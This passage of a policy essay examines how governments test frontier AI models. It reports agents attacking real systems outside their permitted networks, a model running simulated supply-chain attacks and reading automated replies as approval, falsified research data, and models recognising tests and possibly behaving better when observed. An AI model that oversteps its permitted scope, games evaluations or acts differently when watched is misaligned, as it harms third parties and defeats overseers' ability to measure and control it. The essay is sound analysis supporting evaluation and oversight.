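Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models did not misbehave in any of their 44 combined runs. These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

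Several features of the test made such behaviour more likely than in normal use. AISI had switched off the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI adds that the prompt specified which networks the agents could attack, but not how they could use the internet. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions attacked real targets.

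The set-up made the actions possible, as Willison says, but it doesn't fully explain them, because some agents went outside the limits even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Mythos 5 stayed within the limits in 34 of its 43 runs.

The 21% figure would be a poor estimate for normal use, because customers get these models with classifiers on. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The test conditions are closer to those inside an AI company, where staff may use models with fewer safeguards and give them access to valuable systems. This makes the July result relevant to governments worried about internal deployment, even though the classifiers were disabled.

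The incident also showed that AISI's testing lacked live monitoring for misbehaviour by the agents. The misbehaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The evaluators then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has since begun to add live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

### A simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

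AISI then built a test for this kind of behaviour without putting real people at risk. It gave models difficult cyber tasks in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other AI models simulated the result of every action, so the models being tested could not reach any real system. The cyber classifiers were again turned off.

Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the task in 29.2% of its runs (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 never completed one. Completing an attack takes skill as well as inclination, so GPT-5.5 may have scored zero partly because it was less able to finish one, and the rise is not clear evidence of steadily worsening behaviour.

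Clearer instructions greatly reduced the behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports it in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out access more explicitly. The 12% is well below AISI's later figure of 29.2%, so the two publications probably describe different sets of runs. Astra also often asked for permission before acting and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An employee might read such a reply the same way, so the cases in which Astra ignored an explicit limit are more worrying, though much rarer.

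Other tests of the same two models suggest the opposite. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave them a simulated research task in which they could falsify data. OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its staff and had a monitor flag serious misbehaviour.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a simulated attack on outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |
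| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% (36 of 100) | 0.17% (17 of 10,000) |
| Serious flags in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% (73 of 54,218) | 0.063% (34 of 54,218) |

Astra looks much worse than its predecessor in one test and much better in two. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated that summer's attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face, offers an explanation in the AI publication Transformer. He suspects that when particular kinds of misbehaviour fall from a high rate to almost zero, the developer has suppressed those kinds and left the underlying drives in place. AISI's result fits that suspicion because its evaluators had designed a new test, but it doesn't prove it, since the new test may simply be harder.

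Some new tests find no misbehaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed case, and AISI found none when it later tested Astra. Governments need a separate rate for each kind of situation, because one number can't sum up a model's propensity to misbehave. Testers can measure these rates only in situations they have thought of.

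### How many clean runs are enough?

When a test finds no misbehaviour at all, the number of runs determines how much that means. If a model misbehaves at a true rate of p, the chance of seeing nothing in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

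p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a model completes 300 test runs without misbehaving, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. To support a claim that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 runs, evaluators need about 3,000 runs without misbehavior.

Pooling the five models that did nothing wrong in July gives an upper bound of 3/44, or about 7%, on their rate of misbehavior. But each model had only about nine runs on average, and a model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 7.5% chance of getting through nine without incident. A government can therefore learn almost nothing about any one of the five from the July test.

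Small tests can also miss rare behaviour. Astra's rate under the stricter instructions was about 0.4%, so a test of 100 runs would have had a 67% chance of finding nothing, and an evaluator might have reported that the new wording had solved the problem.

Three thousand runs are affordable for short simulated tasks but expensive for long realistic ones. On the simulated company network in AISI's December test, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At those figures, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and take 46,000 hours, or 19 days with 100 runs in parallel. A government could pay for this, but perhaps not for every version of every model. Even with only one failure in 1,000 tasks, a widely used model that carried out a million tasks a day would misbehave 1,000 times a day.

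The rule also assumes that evaluators recognise every failure. If they catch only half, they need 6,000 apparently clean runs to support the same claim. The runs must also be independent, so 3,000 repetitions of one scenario provide little evidence about other scenarios. Astra's two rates show how much changing the instructions alone can affect the result.

### When the model recognises the test

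Even several thousand clean runs may mislead if the model can tell that it is being tested. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness and usually measure it by how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. At a high setting for reasoning effort, Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At Astra's maximum setting, the share was 50.6%. Apollo and OpenAI had earlier seen the share rise from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. The tests differ, so these figures don't form a single trend, but the newer ones are high enough to matter. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

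How much a model's ability to recognise tests weakens the statistics depends on which tests it recognises. Suppose it recognises 50.6% of them at random and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only about 1,480 of 3,000 clean runs are then informative, and the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. Evaluators can correct for that by doing more runs. But the model may recognise a test precisely because it offers an unusual opportunity to misbehave. If it recognises every test in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, all the runs will be clean, and no number of them can put an upper bound on how often it misbehaves outside testing.

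The share of runs with such remarks may also understate or overstate the problem. A model might recognise a test without saying so, or mention the possibility and behave no differently. OpenAI tried to check whether suspicion affected the results of its replayed coding tasks by excluding every case where either model voiced it. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so voiced suspicion does not explain its better result on those tasks.

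Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI reports that Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was a simulation and sometimes spotted real mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, the 29.2% figure overstates the danger. But models can be wrong about whether they are in a simulation. Anthropic's *alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes four incidents in which evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a mistake had connected it to the real internet. A model that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real is therefore unsafe if it can't tell whether they are.

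Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation by name, despite countermeasures, and had also identified one of its human operators. Replaying real work seems more promising. Astra expressed suspicion in only 9.6% of OpenAI's replayed tasks. When a judge model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Governments don't have such records, so they would need the developer's.

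They could also watch for longer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before wider internal use, and that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. The institute still wants tests before deployment, but argues that control should rest more on gradual release and continuous monitoring. That seems right for rare behaviour, since ordinary use produces far more runs than any evaluator can, but it means some of the best evidence on loss of control will come after the model is already in use.

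### Does this testing need to be secret?

The American memorandum of October 2024 treated tests of models' ability to act on their own as unclassified, and AISI publishes much of its work on the subject. The case for openness is strong because, unlike in nuclear testing, judging the answers requires no secret knowledge. Anyone who reads the transcript can see whether an agent left its permitted network. After the July incident, AISI told the affected people, worked with both developers and planned an outside review by METR. Critics such as Willison could then examine the set-up. Classification would have made each of these steps harder and given the public less warning of a risk to ordinary software projects as well as governments.

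The best argument for secrecy is that publishing a test can ruin it, as it can with weapons questions. A model trained on a published scenario may behave well in it without behaving better elsewhere. Details of how AISI builds its simulations could also help later models recognise them. Some tasks are dangerous to publish, because instructions for testing whether a model can copy itself might help someone who wants a model to do so. AISI already withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

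Here too, private tests would address most of these worries without classification. AISI can keep its scenarios from the public, and some from developers too, while publishing the number of runs, the conditions and the failure rate. Its December test worked roughly this way. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the simulated network's security, and AISI published the results with a long list of their limits. Classification makes sense when the test contains state secrets, for example if officials want to know how an agent would behave on a real military or intelligence network. Even then, officials could tell the developer in general terms that its model had exceeded its authority, much as the American nuclear specialists gave Anthropic a list of warning signs without the weapons knowledge behind it.

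## Access before release and the NSA's classified threshold

Most of the tests described so far depended on a developer handing over a model, and promises to do so vary in value. Pre-release access is an outside evaluator's access to a model before the developer offers it to customers or the public. A company can truthfully claim to provide it after lending the government a heavily restricted version for three days. How much an evaluator can learn depends on:

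- the model, which may be the version that the company plans to sell or a stronger one that its staff use;
- the stage, from an unfinished version during training to a product already on sale;
- the safeguards, which the company may leave on, reduce or remove;
- the time, which was three weeks for METR with GPT-5 and three days for Apollo with GPT-6 Astra;
- the right to refuse, meaning the company's freedom to withhold a model and the government's power, if any, to stop a release.

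### The Commerce Department's agreements

The American testing centre has worked under voluntary agreements since August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two. The centre was to get access to "major new models" before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 5 May 2026 the centre, then still CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST. Microsoft has a similar agreement with UK AISI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, so two governments may examine the same model.

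The agreements let evaluators return to a model after its launch, and evaluators often get a version with fewer safeguards. But the announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no power to demand access to a model or delay its release. A developer could probably comply by submitting each new product without ever disclosing a stronger model that only its staff use.

The centre also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. Evaluators from across government can join tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. They can contribute knowledge that Commerce Department staff would not normally have, such as nuclear secrets or which groups are trying to make a pathogen. But other agencies are only permitted to take part, and no public order now requires the nuclear specialists to do so.

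The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements. That total is hard to interpret because it includes assessments from before and after release, and the centre did not say how many models it had tested or for how long. Four brief checks on each of ten models would give the same total as one thorough test on each of forty. Some of the models were state of the art and still unreleased, so evaluators had access to at least a few before the public did, though outsiders do not know whether they had days or months with them.

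### What section 3 of the order provides

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a second route, through the NSA. In May he had rejected a version that would have given the government 90 days of access instead of 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, welcomed the shorter period because developers could comply without delaying their releases. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory.

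Under Section 3 of the White House order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, must develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to learn how its own model scored.

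The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, but the order does not make clear whether this means setting the threshold or deciding whether a model meets it. Read literally, the sentence lets the director set the threshold, while a later clause has "the Federal Government" decide whether a particular model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director both powers. Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) instead says that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA build the process that determines the threshold, and that the director decides whether a given model crosses it. In both interpretations the director judges individual models, which makes practical sense because the NSA has the expertise.

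The order then describes a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and it can help officials choose those partners. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, before attackers have the same tools.

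The 30 days are counted back from the date trusted partners get the model, which can be earlier than public release, the date many accounts use. In the opening example, a developer finishes a model on 1 January and sells it from 1 July. If trusted partners receive it on 1 June, the 30-day review could begin on 2 May, after four months of internal use. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that gave the NSA access for only a weekend would still be within the order's terms. The order requires protection for the company's confidential information and intellectual property, but doesn't call for a version of the model without safeguards.

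The order says that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, so whatever the NSA finds, it cannot use that section to stop a launch.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which followed three days later, provides a different kind of access. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. It also directs several agencies, including the NSA's AI Security Center, to help companies secure data centres and AI technology, which could involve joint testing. Analysts who work with a model every day may learn a lot about what it can do, but they are less likely than evaluators to discover the most that someone could get it to do, because they use it to get their work done.

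### The framework that the public can't read

Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline but decided not to publish it. Outsiders had expected to see it because the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official who replied that a document being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft.

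A larger group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia, discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, writes that those present agreed to it, and describes its terms using press reports and people familiar with the talks. According to these sources, the framework covers closed-source models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one source said that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a version as close to launch as possible, and officials from several agencies review it.

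Testing a nearly finished version gives accurate results but leaves little time to act on them. An early version would give more warning, though its results may be out of date by the launch. The developer could solve this problem by submitting both, but that would mean more work for everyone.

The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This may spare companies that publish weights a burden, although some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The omission is a strange choice for early warning, because review before release matters more for open models. A company can withdraw a closed model from its servers after a late discovery, but nobody can recall published weights. The US government worries most about Chinese open-weight models, whose developers would be unlikely to volunteer for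 an NSA review even if the framework covered them.

Even the number of participants is unknown. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). According to PBS, the White House had said when Trump signed the order that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", because that would chill free speech and innovation. Both statements can be true if access is voluntary. The NSA also has a technical reason to want access to all models, because it can't tell which are above a threshold without measuring some that turn out to be below it.

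Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter:

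| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Among the reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; confidential deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Confidential deliberations; legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; companies' confidential customer lists |

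According to the index, officials were clearing trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework, and were still doing so in mid-September. At least one model must therefore have counted as covered, and the government's part in choosing who gets a model early is already routine. The index does not include what the NSA measured or how long it had the model.

### Four cases

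The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that could help a skilled group make a pathogen but is mediocre at hacking. This gap is probably small for general-purpose models, because one that leads in biology will usually be good at programming too. It is probably larger for models built specifically for biology. The August framework reportedly refers to national security risks, which might include those from such a model, but nobody can rely on that without a definition.

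If the developer submitted the model, the Commerce Department's centre could still test it, with help from other agencies through TRAINS. But a short review would limit what the testers could learn. The Massachusetts trial with novices took eight weeks of laboratory sessions, nearly twice the 30-day maximum for a review under the order. In that time, testers would have to rely on question sets, short experiments and expert judgement.

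Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, told companies, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Breaking Defense likewise concludes that there is no opting out of the NSA's assessment. On paper he is right, but the NSA can't run its benchmark on a model it doesn't have. If a developer withholds a model until launch, the NSA can label it only afterward, too late to give early warning.

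Declining may still be risky, because the government has other powers. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) describes these events and says that OpenAI agreed at about the same time to limit its next models to government-vetted partners. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

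Protect Democracy is suing the government and has an interest in making the system look coercive, and it does not claim that Anthropic had refused a review. Even so, a company deciding whether to volunteer in July would have had these events in mind. Such pressure is a poor substitute for a duty to submit models, because officials can only pressure a company over a model they know about.

A model that the developer plans to use only inside the company has no review date, because the 30-day period counts back from a planned release to partners. The developer could ask whether the model is covered while it is still under development, but it is not required to, and the framework's preference for nearly finished products is a reason not to ask early. The centre's agreements may cover such models, since it has tested unreleased ones, but those could have been products awaiting launch.

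Under one reported term of the framework, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs during the review, and the developer's employees would have limited access to it. If the report is accurate, this is a rare attempt to restrict internal deployment, and it would have been useful in cases such as the attack on Hugging Face, in which an unreleased OpenAI model played a part. But the restriction would last at most 30 days and might begin only after months of unrestricted use. It also gives companies a reason not to volunteer, since staff may rely on the model for daily work.

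Section 3 does not provide for a second review if a model changes after its first, so the NSA could miss an improvement like the one UK AISI found in the later version of Mythos Preview. The Commerce Department's agreements handle this case better because they allow assessment after release. Any rule that requires a new review has to define how much change triggers one. Developers modify their models constantly, so requiring a review after every small change would overwhelm evaluators, but requiring one only after a large change could miss a series of small improvements or the effect of better software tools.

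### Arguments over secrecy and the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' main objection is that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, and nobody outside the agency could catch a mistake. Mistakes are easy to make when applying a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the classified threshold is success in half of all attempts at a simulated attack, and that a model's true success rate is 60%. If the NSA makes ten attempts, there is a 17% chance that the model will score below half and not receive the label. With 100 attempts, the chance is less than 2%. Outsiders can't know how many attempts the NSA makes.

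The NSA's other work also creates a conflict of interest. It gathers intelligence partly by getting into foreign computer systems, so a model that finds unknown flaws is valuable to it. The agency might be tempted to keep such flaws secret for its own use instead of having them repaired, or to set the threshold low so that it sees more models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* lists a head start on offensive cyber capabilities among the review's likely benefits. There is no public evidence that the NSA has misused its access, and people who break into networks are well placed to judge which AI skills are dangerous. The conflict is therefore a reason to have an outside check on the agency, but not to exclude it.

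Hickok, who leads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects mainly to the secrecy. The order does not require unclassified summaries for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Without seeing the criteria, smaller companies and researchers can't tell whether officials apply the threshold consistently. She also cites news that the administration had asked the Commerce Department's centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, although the centre later reported on the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

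She concedes that it makes sense to classify the benchmark so that adversaries can't work out which attacks the government can detect. A secret threshold also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below it. These are good reasons to hide the tasks and the passing score, but not the procedure, because knowing how long a review lasts or who may appeal its result would hardly help a hacker.

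The government nevertheless claims that disclosing the withheld records could cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with what the White House official apparently suggested in August, that the framework was unclassified, though officials may have classified some or all of it since. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the claim. The government has a better case for withholding the names of the trusted partners, which come from companies' confidential customer lists, but it could still publish the criteria for choosing them. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right have asked the White House to release the framework, according to Semafor.

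Voluntary review is easier to defend than secrecy about procedure. Officials set it up in 60 days without waiting for Congress, and a company that cooperates willingly may explain things about its model that a reluctant one would conceal. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" but criticized the NSA's criteria as vague. He also warned that the government could use its influence over trusted partners against companies it dislikes. That fear is reasonable, since the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year and Anthropic had sued.

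The Congressional Research Service names three ways a voluntary system could miss a model: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short. Compulsory review would solve only the first problem. The service also points out that collecting sensitive details of many models on federal systems would attract attackers, and a compulsory system would collect more of those details.

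### Outside assessors or a legal duty

The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the review voluntary and adding a check on the NSA. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts limit work for others, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

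This would deal with errors better than with the conflict of interest. The centres would be independent of AI companies but much less independent of the Defense Department, which would appoint them, funds much of their work and includes the NSA. They might well notice that ten attempts were too few, but they would be less likely to object publicly if the agency kept a useful flaw to itself. The extra step would also take time, and the proposal doesn't address what happens if a developer declines.

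The American AI Security Act deals directly with that case. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's description of the bill allows a comparison with the order:

| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Voluntary | Mandatory for covered models |
| Dangers | Cyber | Cyber; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
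| What the NSA receives | The model | The model, plus information on its training, safety tests and planned deployment |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more |
| Changes after review | No provision | New review before deployment of a substantially modified model |
| Effect on release | None | Generally has to wait until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations |

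The bill covers biological risks, unwilling developers and modified models, but it may not cover developers' internal use of models, because the duty applies before a release or deployment. Sixty days would barely be enough for a laboratory trial as long as the one in Massachusetts, and would leave almost no time to analyse the results. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. This protects companies from endless delay, but a dangerous model could go on sale because the NSA lacked the staff to meet the deadline.

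The bill would worsen the concentration of power more than the order does. The NSA would gain influence over whether a company could release its product at all, while the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the NSA and others. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That may be true of private testers, but the research centres in the Federation's proposal already do classified work, so Congress could combine the two proposals.

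At last report, the bill had been referred to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they disagree on who should do the reviewing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. She wants to put a civilian agency in charge so that people outside the intelligence services can question its decisions.

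## The staff, money and independence of government evaluators

The Commerce Department already has a civilian agency that tests frontier models. Whether it could take on the reviews Trahan has in mind depends on more than access agreements. A government evaluator needs researchers who can draw out a model's full capabilities and interpret its behavior, along with computing power, secure buildings, security clearances and money for salaries. It also needs enough independence to report results that the White House or the developer would rather not hear.

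Evaluators who lack competence tend to report that a model can't do something when they have merely failed to elicit the ability, which gives ministers false reassurance. Skilled evaluators who lack resources test too few models, too briefly. Three thousand runs on AISI's simulated company network would cost about $500,000, or 5% of the American centre's yearly appropriation, to test one model in one setting. If evaluators lack independence, their findings may be correct but still be softened or never reach anyone who would act on them. This last failure is the hardest for outsiders to notice, because they can't tell a suppressed report from a test that never took place.

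### Money and staff

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research, according to an April 2026 letter to House appropriators from 26 companies, universities and advocacy groups. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's total for this year at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

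UK AISI has far more money than the American centre. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published by the Associated Press in November 2026, puts the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the centre's funding. The two ratios imply similar British budgets, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million. They probably differ because only one counts the loan.

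| | CAISSI (United States) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80–90 million, judging by the press comparisons |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISSI's |
| Legal standing | Research unit within NIST; no power to compel developers | Government body; no direct regulatory powers |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements, before and after release | Voluntary, before and after release |
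| Publication | Since June 2026, assessments of Chinese models only | Results on American and Chinese models, and on its own mistakes |

The developers' own documents suggest that the difference matters. Transformer points out that the documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. This is weak evidence, since the centre may have reported its findings privately. Its researchers have a good reputation, and one of them, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models. The centre seems to lack people more than skill, yet on 30 September NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed all six of its teams, including those for cyber and for chemistry and biology, as "not hiring at this time". The teams can hire only US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers.

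A bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would write the centre into law and authorize $20 million a year. The House science committee advanced it unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, and he offered and then withdrew an amendment for that amount. A House rule capped the figure at $20 million, according to Transformer. A statute would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or take away its tasks. But unless Congress added rules on appointments and publication, officials could still remove its director or withhold its reports, and they appear to have done both in 2026.

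### What stopped in June 2026

The centre announced its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. By 11 May, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported that, according to people familiar with the matter, White House officials had wanted it gone while they finished Executive Order 14409 (republished in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

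The same report, from the week after Trump signed the order, is the main source for the halt in publication. Administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model evaluation. They also complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The White House did not address the halt but said the whole administration was working closely together.

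Associated Press's report in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was too broad. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report, is dated 8 July, and an assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. The centre's news list at NIST also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and a guide to handling incidents during training and evaluation. All three models are Chinese. The list has no assessment devoted to an American model since the centre stopped being the AI Safety Institute in 2025, so it may already have been publishing little about American models before the reported halt.

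The halt only partly limits the government's own knowledge, because the centre still tests models and briefs other agencies. But members of Congress can't compare what the centre found with what the administration did.

Some members asked about this in August. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August with four sets of questions:

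- Why had the White House removed two directors, and why had the centre taken down the agreements and stopped publishing assessments?
- What would the department do about Kimi K3, whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in tests?
- How would it measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models without a permanent director?
- Would the centre test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

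The last question was his main concern. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, but the centre's recent assessments reportedly left this out. Ten days before Khanna's letter, five Democratic senators had asked how the administration decides to restrict access to American models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Their letter was more about the export controls on Anthropic and the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 than about the centre's reports.

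Members of the minority party can ask such questions but can't force an answer. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in October that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026)). Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas once they take control of both chambers in January.

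### Closer to the White House

The centre had three leaders in 2026. In April, the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. Khanna's letter says at one point that the White House ousted Fall too, but Financial Express reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason for his departure. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting director since then, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

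Formally, the centre reports to Raman. Two former officials told Associated Press that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. The Information reported in October, according to CNA, that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. If these accounts are right, an official who told the centre to stop publishing will supervise some of its most senior staff.

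Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings in deference to the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. No one has pointed to a finding that was altered, but outsiders would be unlikely to see one.

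Supporters of the move expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. The events of June support this argument. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and that the evaluations had little influence on it.

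Britain's experience suggests that evaluators can have close ties to senior government and still publish. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Yet AISI has reported that it failed to notice misbehaving agents for three days. The comparison is limited because most of AISI's unwelcome results concern American companies, and a British minister has less to lose from those than an American official does. Still, it suggests that whom evaluators report to is less of a danger than who can change or withhold their reports. The centre could brief the White House every day if its written findings also went, unedited, to the relevant committees of Congress.

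The centre's funding is less certain. Kratsios told the House science committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", but Congress sets its budget, which had not visibly risen by November despite the White House's involvement since the spring.

### Hiring from the companies under test

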